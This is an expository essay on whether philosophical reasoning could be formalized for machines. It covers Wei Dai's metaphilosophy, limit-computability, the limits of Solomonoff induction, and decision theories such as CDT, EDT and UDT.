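# Is Philosophical Reasoning a Computation That AI Could Formalize?

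## What Wei Dai asked in 2019 and how he described philosophy as a computation

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and what makes it succeed. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his contributions to decision theory and AI safety, asked whether anyone could understand philosophical reasoning well enough to specify it for a machine. His main attempt at an answer is a short essay from February 2019. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives seven overlapping descriptions of what people are doing when they do philosophy, several of which come from the theory of computation.

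Dai worries that a powerful AI, or a civilization of people and AIs together, would likely cause what he calls astronomical waste if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas, losing most of the value the future could have held. For example, whether insects matter morally is now a topic for seminars, but it would affect how to design a system that reshapes a planet. In a companion post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai argued that a good long-term future seems to need right answers to many questions that people find hard to answer. His 2010 essay, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, had already proposed two ways to cope. People could either solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy within decades, or solve metaphilosophy and program an AI to do the rest. He was optimistic about neither, but thought the route through metaphilosophy was slightly easier, or at least less tried.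 More recently, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he added that protecting people from AI-powered persuasion may also require solving metaphilosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai from June 2026, begins with the still open question of whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Programs, halting and probability

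A Turing machine is an idealized computer. It has a tape of squares that hold symbols, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table gives, for each state and symbol, what to write, where to move and which state comes next. A Turing machine can do whatever any known computer can do, given enough time and tape. A problem is computable if some Turing machine always stops with the right answer.

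Some well-posed problems are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. If a program H could, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program and runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D.

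The other tool is probability. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence, and Bayesian updating turns these into probabilities that take the evidence into account. For a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

A hypothesis becomes more probable if it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did on average, and less probable if it made the evidence less likely. The sum in the denominator only makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. The rule doesn't specify where $P(h)$ comes from.

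### Confusing questions and unfamiliar cases

Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, the ones for which they have no established method. A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* had pointed out that once a question stops being confusing, it stops being philosophy. Physics used to be natural philosophy, economics grew out of moral philosophy, and philosophy of mind came before psychology. This partly explains philosophy's reputation for getting nowhere, since its successes end up under other names. Another commenter in the same thread defined philosophy as any academic study not otherwise classified. If that definition is right, there may be no single computation for Dai to specify, because the questions in a leftover category need not all yield to the same method.

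*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests that the leftovers may all be cases unlike the ones on which people formed their habits of judgment, which machine-learning researchers call distributional shift. One of Dai's examples is the choice between torturing one person and putting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of an immense number of people. Nobody has practice with that choice, but people can notice that it is strange, feel confused, and reason about it instead of answering by reflex. Dai thinks this reasoning can sometimes extend old judgments to new cases in a principled way.

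A commenter replied that a Bayesian reasoner with a wide prior could do much the same, and that "confusion" is what happens when new evidence spreads out its beliefs. The commenter gave the example of a coin that lands heads 1,000 times and then tails. To put numbers on it, suppose a gambler starts with probability 1/2 on "this coin always lands heads" and 1/2 on "this coin has some fixed bias, and every bias is equally likely". The run of heads has probability 1 under the always-heads hypothesis and 1/1,001 under the unknown-bias hypothesis, so the gambler ends up about 99.9% sure of always-heads. A single tail reduces that probability to zero. The gambler now has a range of possible biases to consider and good reason to stop betting heavily until more flips come in.

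That is a decent formal account of noticing that something is off. It works because the unknown-bias hypothesis was in the prior from the start. If a gambler had put all the probability on always-heads, Bayes' rule would have given zero divided by zero when the coin landed tails. The rule shifts probability among hypotheses but doesn't cover criticism of the prior. Dai had made the related point in 2010 that a Bayesian reasoner with a fixed prior could not realize that the prior was wrong, although people apparently can. He had in mind the universal prior, which favours hypotheses with short programs.

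### From single problems to methods

Dai suggests that philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems. His argument, that there seems to be no reason to think otherwise, is thin. He says more about how slow philosophy is. People can spend their lives on a philosophical problem without becoming very confident in an answer, and humanity has worked on some of these problems for thousands of years without finishing. A sceptic could read the same record as evidence that the method isn't general. The fields that grew out of philosophy are better evidence for its generality.

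*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* relies mainly on a description of philosophy as a method that works on anything but is very slow. If people have such a method, it makes sense to use it to find faster ones. Solving a given problem is object-level work, while choosing or judging the method for solving such problems is meta-level work. Dai thinks the history of philosophy is largely a move from the object level to the meta level. Natural philosophers once tried to settle scientific questions by philosophical argument, and philosophers of science later took on the question of how science should proceed. Philosophers work on logic and the foundations of mathematics, and leave individual mathematical problems to mathematicians. In decision theory, they look for a rule that takes beliefs and preferences and returns an action, so they don't need to deliberate from scratch about each decision. The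 last step is to use philosophy on metaphilosophy, in the hope of finding a faster way to do philosophy.

If philosophy needs $P$ hours to solve one problem of some kind, and a method for the whole kind takes $M$ hours to find and then $c$ hours per problem, working at the meta level saves time once there are more than $M/(P-c)$ problems. For example, if philosophy takes 1,000 hours per problem, the method takes 10, and finding the method takes 50,000, the method saves time once there are at least 51 problems. Inventing decision theory to make one minor choice would take too long, but it seems worthwhile for a machine that will make millions of choices. This all assumes that $M$ is finite, meaning that a method exists and people can find it.

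By his account in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai's own career followed the same path. At about ten he was interested in science, and at fifteen in the philosophy of science. At twenty he found that Bayesian probability and the universal prior seemed to solve the philosophy of science elegantly, apart from some stubborn puzzles about copying and forgetting. At twenty-five he turned to decision theory to understand where probability comes from. Decision theory in turn seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so at thirty-five he turned to metaphilosophy to understand what doing philosophy is. He estimates that at each step, 90 to 99% of the people who had come that far went no further.

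Commenters on the 2010 essay tried to list what philosophy had spun off in the past 150 years or so. They came up with psychology; mathematical logic, which was fully separate by about 1930; the logics of necessity and knowledge, which Saul Kripke put on a solid footing around 1960 and computer scientists now use; and utility theory, decision theory and subjective probability. Most of these are methods, as Dai's description would lead one to expect, but psychology is a subject with methods of its own. So the meta-level description covers much of what philosophy has produced, but not all of it.

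One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* rejected the description outright, arguing that philosophy is good at questions but bad at answers. In this view, philosophy is an "asker and slicer" that cuts a small, manageable piece off a big question and hands it to another science. It doesn't solve problems itself, including meta problems. The commenter allowed for exceptions, namely truth tables, which came from philosophers who both posed a question and answered it, and Karl Popper's outline of a method for science. These exceptions are awkward for the commenter's view because both are methods, which makes them excellent examples of meta-level work. Another commenter countered that philosophers propose answers all the time but lack a way to get rid of the bad ones, so candidate answers accumulate faster than anyone can eliminate them. For some 2,300 years the accepted account of knowledge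 was justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. The dispute matters for formalization because a machine that only had to slice questions well would need a quite different specification from one that had to judge answers.

A harder objection in the thread is that there is no clear reason the meta level would be any easier. Someone who could not understand mathematics, for example, would be unlikely to get far in meta-mathematics. Another commenter argued more carefully that to believe some computation X would solve a hard philosophical problem Y, one must already know a good deal about Y or problems like it. Automating a skill has also tended to be harder than having it, as people walked long before anyone could program a robot to walk. In this commenter's most hopeful story, philosophers first make a lot of progress on object-level problems, then notice "generators",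 recurring patterns of solution that carry over from one domain to another, and finally find reasons to trust the generators on new problems.

Dai answered that a class of problems can be easier to understand than a particular problem in it. A programmer who has no idea how to handle some complicated decision can still build a machine with a good decision theory that handles it. He also thinks people can already do the philosophical equivalent of walking, only very slowly, so the comparison to walking doesn't show how much object-level progress has to come first. The point about classes is right, but the programmer needs a good decision theory and some way to recognize one, which is the kind of knowledge the commenter thought would have to come out of object-level work.

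A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* wrote that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem reaches metaphilosophy by definition, and that a category so large usually means somebody is confused. The commenter had followed a similar path to more abstract questions and then turned back, suspecting that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it.

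### Complexity, proof and debate

Dai reasons that if philosophy can solve every problem in some very large class, it must be at least as complex as any problem in that class. Complexity here means the resources a solution needs, whether computing time, memory, the years a group of people would take, or the number of rounds of DEBATE, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He expects philosophy to be highly complex by any such measure.

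A late commenter pointed out that this does not follow. By Dai's own account, the task of philosophy is to find the method, and the worst case concerns the difficulty of running it. Truth tables show how different these two difficulties can be. To check whether a formula of elementary logic is true in every case, list all combinations of true and false for its variables and work out the formula for each. This method is easy to state, but running it on a formula with 100 variables takes $2^{100}$ rows, or about $10^{30}$. So the difficulty of the hardest problem a method solves is not a lower bound on the difficulty of finding the method. It is not an upper bound either, because judging methods can be harder than running them. Every program that stops does so without help, but no program can sort all the programs that stop from those that don't.

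The vocabulary borrowed from complexity theory is also imprecise here. Complexity classes apply to infinite families of questions, so a single yes-or-no question such as "does mathematics describe real objects?" has no complexity in this sense. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, and the only difficulty is knowing which.

From outside, philosophy looks like a debate that never ends, with arguments, counterarguments, replies to those, and arguments about how to judge them all. Mathematicians can end a debate by producing a proof. Dai compares this to NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, however hard it was to find. Someone may find a gap in the proof, and the mathematician who offered it may repair it, but the debate usually ends there. There may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle everything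 in philosophy.

One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explained the difference by calling philosophy "weakly verifiable argumentation". A mathematical proof breaks down into agreed kinds of steps, each of which takes a small fixed time to check. Philosophers have no such agreement. An argument nobody has thought of yet might overturn any step they propose, and a further argument might overturn that one. They can make progress if they have a good sense of which arguments are sound, but they never reach certainty. A problem becomes mathematics when someone finds agreed axioms and an exact statement of it, and science when someone finds a trusted way to test the arguments, such as repeating an experiment. The commenter left open whether all of philosophy rests on some set of axioms that people have so far lacked the computing power to find. This seems the most useful of the replies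 because it identifies checking answers as the obstacle. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, also considers this the biggest part of the challenge for AI.

(Mathematics does not escape philosophy entirely, of course. A proof settles what follows from the axioms, and another commenter noted that people accept axioms because they find them intuitively appealing.)

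### A machine that may change its answer

In his last description, Dai compares philosophy to the General Turing Machine (GTM), which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defined in 2000. Schmidhuber's baseline machines in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* write their output once and cannot go back over it. A GTM can move back along its output, overwrite it and delete from the end, and it may run forever. Its output converges if, for every position $n$, there is some time $t_n$ after which the first $n$ symbols are right and never change again. The definition does not require that anyone be able to work out $t_n$.

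This small change brings the halting problem within reach, in a sense. To decide whether a program $p$ ever stops:

1. Write "no".
2. Run $p$, step by step.
3. If $p$ stops, replace "no" with "yes".

If $p$ stops, the "no" eventually changes to a permanent "yes", and if $p$ runs forever, the "no" stays and is correct. The final answer is therefore right for every program. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, because someone who sees "no" on the tape cannot tell whether it is final. Nor can anyone calculate a safe waiting time for each program, since waiting that long and then reading the answer would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Problems like this are limit-computable, meaning that a program can revise its answer finitely many times and end on the right one, without ever signalling that it has.

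Dai sees philosophy in a similar way. People keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive, and even if they have reached the right answer, they have no way to know it. The halting procedure differs from philosophy in that it changes its answer at most once and its "yes" is final, while in philosophy either answer may later be revised. Mathematicians looking for a proof are in the same position as the halting procedure: a program that lists all proofs from given axioms until it reaches one of a certain statement stops exactly if that statement has a proof, so finding a proof is conclusive, but not having found one yet is not. Schmidhuber gives an example in which the answer can change twice. To find out whether a string of symbols is a complete program for some machine, a procedure writes "no" and feeds in the symbols as the machine requests them. It changes the answer to "yes" when the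 machine has requested them all, and back to "no" if the machine requests another.

The comparison has a gap in it, though, and the gap is where one would most like some help. Anyone can see that the halting procedure converges, because it is three lines long and there are only two cases to consider. Nobody has shown that philosophical debate converges on anything, let alone on the truth. A GTM counts as having solved a problem only if its output settles on the right answer, so to call philosophy a GTM that solves philosophical problems is to assume that the debate ends well. Schmidhuber also proved that no general test could fill the gap. No GTM can tell, for every GTM program, whether its output will settle or fluctuate forever, even if the machine doing the telling may itself revise its verdict finitely many times. The proof is Turing's trick again: build a program that settles if the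 verdict on it is "fluctuates", and flips back and forth forever if the verdict is "settles". (This rules out a test that works for all programs. It leaves open that somebody could prove convergence for one particular way of doing philosophy.)

Because the guarantee covers only the limit, a GTM's output after a thousand years could still be the opposite of its final answer. But one can compare methods by how often they make people change their minds along the way. Commenters on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* discussed a proposal of this sort by the philosopher Kevin T. Kelly, who holds that inquiry must reverse itself several times before it reaches the truth, so a good method keeps reversals to a minimum. His proposal is an exact meta-level standard for reasoners who never learn that they have reached the truth.

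### Three claims about the computation

Calling philosophy a computation can mean at least three things: that some computation in human brains produces philosophy, that people could write that computation down and understand it (which Dai calls a white-box solution), or that engineers could train a machine to imitate it.

The claim about brains implies neither of the others. Even if a computable process does everything a philosopher does, the shortest description of that process might be far too long for anyone to follow. A perfect neuron-by-neuron record would reproduce the philosopher, mistakes included, without explaining what makes an argument good. It would not formalize the philosopher's reasoning, because that requires stating the reasoning exactly enough for a machine to carry it out and having reasons to think the statement is right. Imitation may also fail, because training works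 from what people can observe. Dai notes that a reasoner may have internal state that nobody can observe, and that without an understanding of the original there is no good way to know that the copy would converge to the same answers. Even if the training succeeded, it would produce a working philosopher but not a white-box solution.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* gave the halting problem as a reason why a solution to metaphilosophy is out of reach, but this overestimates what the halting problem forbids. The three-line procedure above is a complete white-box account of a way to tackle that problem. Anyone can understand the procedure and prove that it ends up right, but it doesn't signal when it has finished. If philosophy is like that, people might write down exactly how to do it and still be unsure of the results.

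Dai does not ask for that signal. When a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* asked how anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy, he replied that he imagined understanding what people are doing when they do philosophy, "or what we should be doing", about as well as people now understand what it is to do mathematics or science. These two can differ, since an account of good reasoning need not describe anything that happens in a brain. He added that he would like an even better understanding than that, because the current account of science has a problem with induction.

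## Learning from evidence: what Solomonoff induction formalizes and what it leaves out

Bayes' rule leaves the choice of prior open. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Prediction from this prior is now called Solomonoff induction, and it is probably the best example of turning a philosophical question, how to learn from experience, into mathematics. Saarinen notes in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025) that people often regard it as a gold standard for formal theories of learning.

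### Weighting programs by length

Suppose 0s and 1s arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Almost any record of observations fits this form once encoded in binary. A hypothesis is a program that makes such predictions, and a program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the probability of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. A 20-bit program has weight $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, and each additional bit halves the weight. The programs come from a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so their weights add up to no more than one.

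If program $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives probability $\mu_i(x)$ to the whole sequence $x$ seen so far, the combined predictor, or mixture, gives $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains what makes this mixture attractive. Let the loss in each round be $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that then arrived. The loss is 0 bits for a correct prediction made with certainty, 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for 1/1,024. The losses over all rounds add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the whole sequence. Since $\xi(x)$ is a sum that includes the term $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, it cannot be smaller than that term, so

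$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu_i(x) - \log_2 w_i.$$

So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a 20-bit program by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. If that program is always right and certain, the mixture can give the correct symbol a probability of one half or less in at most 20 rounds, because each such round adds at least one bit to its loss. The bound doesn't depend on where the sequence comes from.

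Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction provides a mathematical basis for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, though many admirers of the method think it does. The proof of the bound works for any positive weights that sum to at most one, and the same family of priors has other mathematical descriptions that don't explicitly involve program length. The method is reliable because no program in the mixture has weight zero. The bound therefore doesn't justify preferring short programs, though doing so may still be wise.

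### A pattern that the predictor cannot learn

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hoped to build a formal logic of induction. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such method could meet two reasonable demands: that it eventually pick up every computable pattern, and that it be computable itself. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument:

1. Take any computable predictor.
2. Work out what probabilities it gives to the next symbol.
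3. Write down a symbol to which it gives at most one half. There always is one, since the two probabilities add up to one.
4. Show the predictor that symbol and go back to step 2.

The resulting sequence is computable because each step is. The predictor loses at least one bit in every round, so it never learns the sequence, while the program that generates the sequence could predict it without loss.

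The sequence can be simple. Suppose a gambler thinks that a coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. After $k$ ones in $n$ flips, this gambler gives the next 1 a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Each bit of the sequence is the one the gambler considers less likely, with ties going to 1. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It is then 2/3, so the second bit is 0. Next it is 1/2 again, which gives a 1, and then 3/5, which gives a 0. The sequence continues as 101010 and so on forever. The gambler never learns this pattern, because the prior excludes patterns in the order of the flips.

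Adding "the symbols alternate" to the gambler's hypotheses would fix this failure, but the improved predictor is also computable, so the same four steps produce a new sequence that it fails to predict.

Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be computable. A program that mixed all computable predictors would need a list of them that left out every program that gets stuck on some input, and no program can produce such a list. Around 1970 the mathematician Leonid Levin relaxed this requirement by including programs that may get stuck. The probabilities of 0 and 1 can then add up to less than one, with the remainder going to programs that never print another symbol. A program can list all the programs in this wider class. Running more and more of them for longer and longer gives estimates of $\xi(x)$ that rise towards the true value and never fall.

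A prediction is a ratio, $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, where $x1$ is the sequence $x$ followed by a 1. Estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, at unknown rates, so the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg shows that no procedure can give estimates of the prediction that only rise. Suppose some procedure did. We could then write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, which must happen eventually because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern. The true probability would also be above one half, since later estimates could only be higher. We could then write a 0, go back to writing 1s, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor keeps giving its 0s a probability below one half, which contradicts the guarantee that the predictor learns every computable sequence.

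The Solomonoff-Levin predictions are therefore only limit-computable, like the output of Schmidhuber's machine. A program can approach them, but nobody can tell how close it has come. Leike and Hutter (2018), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, proved that AIXI, an idealized agent that uses such predictions to choose actions, is not even limit-computable.

If we count limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods, the universal method should do as well as any of them. Putnam's argument then applies again one level up, with the aid of a device that solves the halting problem. Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens at every higher level.

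To make a prediction, one has to stop the approximation and use the current estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument against computable predictors applies to it. Otherwise, part of the method remains unformalized.

### The aliens' box

Wei Dai raised a different worry from Putnam's, about what a predictor can believe rather than what it can learn. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagined aliens who tell people on Earth that some laws of physics are not computable, and who sell sealed boxes that solve the halting problem. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it passes. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses the universal prior, so it assigns zero probability to the existence of such a box and attributes every correct answer to luck.

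The AI does so because its prior contains only programs, and no program answers every halting question correctly. The hypothesis that the box works therefore starts with probability zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise. People would presumably be doubtful at first but eventually convinced. Dai concluded that the formalism fails to capture the ordinary notion of induction.

Basing the prior on a more powerful kind of machine, one that can consult a halting box, leaves the same problem, because the aliens could then offer a box that solves the halting problem for those machines. Dai had earlier suggested weighting hypotheses instead by the length of their definitions in set theory, the usual language for the foundations of mathematics. He came to think that this fails too, because the aliens could offer a device that decides whether any statement of set theory is true. The logician Alfred Tarski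 had proved that a formal language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, because if it could, someone could write a sentence in it equivalent to "this sentence is not true". The device would therefore have no definition in the language, and its weight would again be zero.

Dai (2009) offered a more general argument in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Given any prior $P$ over objects that can be listed in order, and an extremely small number that is quick to write down, one can describe an object as the first on the list to which $P$ gives a probability below that number. This description is short, so a prior that favours objects with short descriptions should not make the object so improbable. But $P$ does, because the object was chosen for having a probability below that number.

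One reply is that this phrase isn't a description in the relevant sense, because the universal prior counts only descriptions from which a program can produce the object. If $P$ is not computable, there may be no program that can follow this one. This is true of the universal prior, but it doesn't answer Dai, who thinks a prior ought to count other descriptions too. Abram Demski, another participant in the thread, questioned whether length should be the only thing that matters. Dai then reworked his argument so that it didn't rely on length. From any well-defined $P$ he constructed another prior that gives certain objects more probability than $P$ does, by factors that grow without limit. To keep the total at one, it multiplies the probability of every other object by the same constant, which adds only a fixed amount of loss. So no well-defined prior is the best, because the same construction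 would improve on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, gave a stronger reply. He argued that Solomonoff induction competes with every computable way of reasoning about the universe, including reasoning about uncomputable things, and so does not assume that the universe itself is computable. The 20-bit bound supports him, because it holds for every sequence, even one that no program could generate. If a person's thinking is computable, some program in the mixture predicts as that person would after testing the box. The mixture's total prediction error, measured in bits, can exceed that program's by only a fixed amount. For example, if the aliens supply two boxes and the scientists put the same questions to both, the predictor will learn to predict that the second box will give the same answers as the first, though no program in its prior is a halting box.

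Dai agreed that a computable person could not win a prediction game against the universal prior, then looked for other games. In one, a being more powerful than any computer always picks the symbol to which the universal predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor is wrong every time, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that the right measure is logarithmic loss, not the number of wrong guesses, and the arithmetic supports him. A predictor that always assigns probability one half to each symbol loses exactly $n$ bits in $n$ rounds. The universal predictor loses at least $n$ bits and at most $n$ plus a constant, so its probabilities must get closer and closer to one half.

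Yudkowsky asked for a case without a malicious superintelligence, and Dai found one. It is a sequence made of runs of 1s, each followed by a single 0, and the lengths of the runs are busy beaver numbers. A busy beaver number is the largest output that any stopping program of a given size can produce, and these numbers grow faster than any computable function. In every round, a bet on 1 pays $2^{-100}$ whatever happens, and a bet on 0 pays 1 only if a 0 arrives. A person who knows how the sequence works will soon always bet on 1, since nobody can work out when the next 0 is due. The universal predictor keeps giving a 0 a probability slightly above $2^{-100}$ at positions that are easy to describe, such as twice the length of the last run, so it bets on 0 there and gets nothing. Each mistake loses only $2^{-100}$, but the predictor makes more mistakes in every run, so its total loss has no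 limit.

Yudkowsky's defence holds for prediction scored by logarithmic loss, but not for every bet someone might make with those predictions. It also does not cover a case Dai raised early in the exchange, in which people use uncomputable physics to extend their own thinking. Their reasoning would no longer match any program in the mixture, so the bound would not apply to them.

### Which machine measures the length?

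The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's programs when given a description of that machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call this choice a big open question. For Solomonoff induction, it changes the bounds only by a constant, because one universal machine can run another's programs through a translator. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a 20-bit program becomes a 1,020-bit program, and the bound on extra loss rises accordingly. AIXI has no such guarantee, and Leike and Hutter describe choices of machine that make it misbehave drastically.

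A constant can still matter a great deal. Suppose we modify an ordinary universal machine. If a program begins with 1, the new machine ignores the rest and prints ten 0s followed by 1s forever. If the program begins with 0, the machine drops that bit and runs the rest as before. The new machine is also universal, but it puts half of its prior weight on one odd sequence. After ten 0s, its predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half. If an eleventh 0 arrives, the odd hypothesis is ruled out and the two machines' predictions agree from then on. But we could have built in a thousand 0s or a billion. Sterkenburg points out that, for any particular finite set of data, two universal priors can differ by any factor.

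Defenders usually answer that all these priors converge as data accumulate, at least with probability one when a computable process generates the data. To the complaint that nobody can compute the predictions, they answer that one can approximate them. Sterkenburg cites a 2023 paper by the philosopher Neth, who argued that defenders can't rely on both answers. Any usable approximation is computable, so by Putnam's argument there are computable patterns that it never learns. A different approximation may miss different patterns, and the two may disagree forever.

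Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor, even the gambler who never notices 101010, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and some way of cutting the calculation short. So the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable predictor until someone also argues for a particular machine and cut-off. That argument has to come from outside the theory, which ranks all the universal priors equally.

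Most Bayesian philosophers already thought something close to this. On what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, a prior expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification, and it suits some circumstances and not others. Under a similar principle in machine learning, known as "no free lunch", a method that learns well in some situations must fail in others. Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, who found that certain neural networks favour functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. He thinks the finding may be important, but that linking it to Solomonoff's prior explains little. The useful question is which kinds of data suit that preference, and why.

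### Revising the prior

Dai ended his 2005 message by asking whether induction is unformalizable, whether people have just not found the right formalism, or whether their intuitions about it are wrong. Much of induction has been formalized. Given a list of hypotheses and their weights, the mathematics determines what to predict and limits how much worse those predictions can be than those of the best hypothesis on the list. People use argument to choose the list, the weights and when to stop calculating. In Dai's terms this is meta-level work, which also produced the theory of Solomonoff induction.

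Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite would be an improvement. Dai objected that a machine should also act on improvements that are likely but unproven, as people often do, though he had no theory of how to handle uncertainty about mathematics. He also objected that the Gödel machine starts from fixed axioms about its environment, which serve as a prior. Schmidhuber held that all such assumptions can be stated exactly, since otherwise nobody could write scientific papers about them. Dai replied that nobody knows how to state the assumption that the environment has a short mathematical description, if "mathematical" is to mean more than "computable".

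Putnam's argument limits what any such machine could achieve. Suppose a program makes predictions, notices when its hypotheses are failing, and uses a computable rule to replace its prior. The program and its rule together are still one computable predictor, so the four steps produce a pattern that it never learns, even with all its revisions.

But the same goes for people if their reasoning is computable. Some computable sequence would defeat a person, or the whole scientific community, including all their ways of changing their minds. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that people have a way of learning that machines must lack. It rules out a final formalism, a computable method that learns every computable pattern, and Dai's arguments suggest that richer languages have no final prior either. Neither result shows that induction cannot be formalized. Nobody in these exchanges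 had written down how people come to suspect that the right hypothesis is missing from their list, as the scientists would after enough tests of the aliens' box. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* treats a mind that cannot do this as defective, on the grounds that a mistake in a prior seems to be an objective fact and not a quirk of human psychology. Dai was unsure how to check that intuition.

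## Choosing between decision theories: when the algorithm itself is in question

An agent that has probabilities still needs a rule for acting on them. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. In some cases, two precisely defined versions of this rule give opposite answers, and philosophers have no agreed procedure for choosing between them.

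### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Its predictions are right, say, 99% of the time. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about the choice.

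Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs each action's outcomes by their probability given that the player takes that action. The predictor has probably foreseen the player's choice, so taking one box is worth 99% of $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth the visible $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000, or $11,000.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), only an action's effects matter, and the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Since taking both is $1,000 better in either case, the player doesn't need to know how likely the million is.

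Either calculation takes a few lines of code. The evidential program needs the probability of each outcome given each action, and the causal program needs a model of what the actions affect. With those inputs, the evidential program takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, and the causal program takes both at any accuracy. The two programs can agree on every fact of the case, so more evidence would not bring them together. (Supplying the causal model is not always routine. The works cited in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) include a 2011 article whose title announces that causal decision theorists should take one box.)

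An obvious way to test decision theories is to compare how much money their followers win. On average, one-boxers leave with $990,000 and two-boxers with $11,000. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor rewards people who are going to choose badly, and that each one-boxer still left $1,000 behind. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it standard lore that being irrational can be an advantage. For example, nobody would blackmail a man known to expose blackmailers however much it hurts him, so he does better than a sensible man who would pay up. If that is right, winnings partly measure how different kinds of agents are treated, and anyone who ranks decision theories by winnings has already taken a side in this dispute.

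### Choosing a policy before the coin lands

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) came out of puzzles like this one. Its difference from the other two theories is clearest in a case involving a coin flip. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

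Before the toss, an agent that would pay had an expected gain of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and an agent that would refuse had an expected gain of zero. But once an agent updates on tails, it gives heads a probability of zero. Paying then loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so the agent refuses, whether it reasons causally or evidentially.

A UDT agent pays. It looks for the best policy, which is a complete plan of what to do in every situation, and it uses the prior throughout:

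$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior probability of a possible world $w$, and $U(w,\pi)$ is the value of the outcome in that world if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The coin case has two worlds and two policies, so the sum is short. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains that the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, and that learning which one is real does not change the calculation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that neither of the two standard formulations of decision theory can describe an ideal procedure for machines to approximate, and that choosing between policies is a promising step towards one.

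Updating can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. An evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, since the choice provides no further evidence about what they contain. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces a test question that asks whether a woman about to face this problem should buy and wear a sleep mask. If she reasons evidentially, she should, because without seeing the boxes she will take only one, and the predictor will probably have filled it. A UDT agent doesn't need the mask because it plans to take one box whatever it sees.

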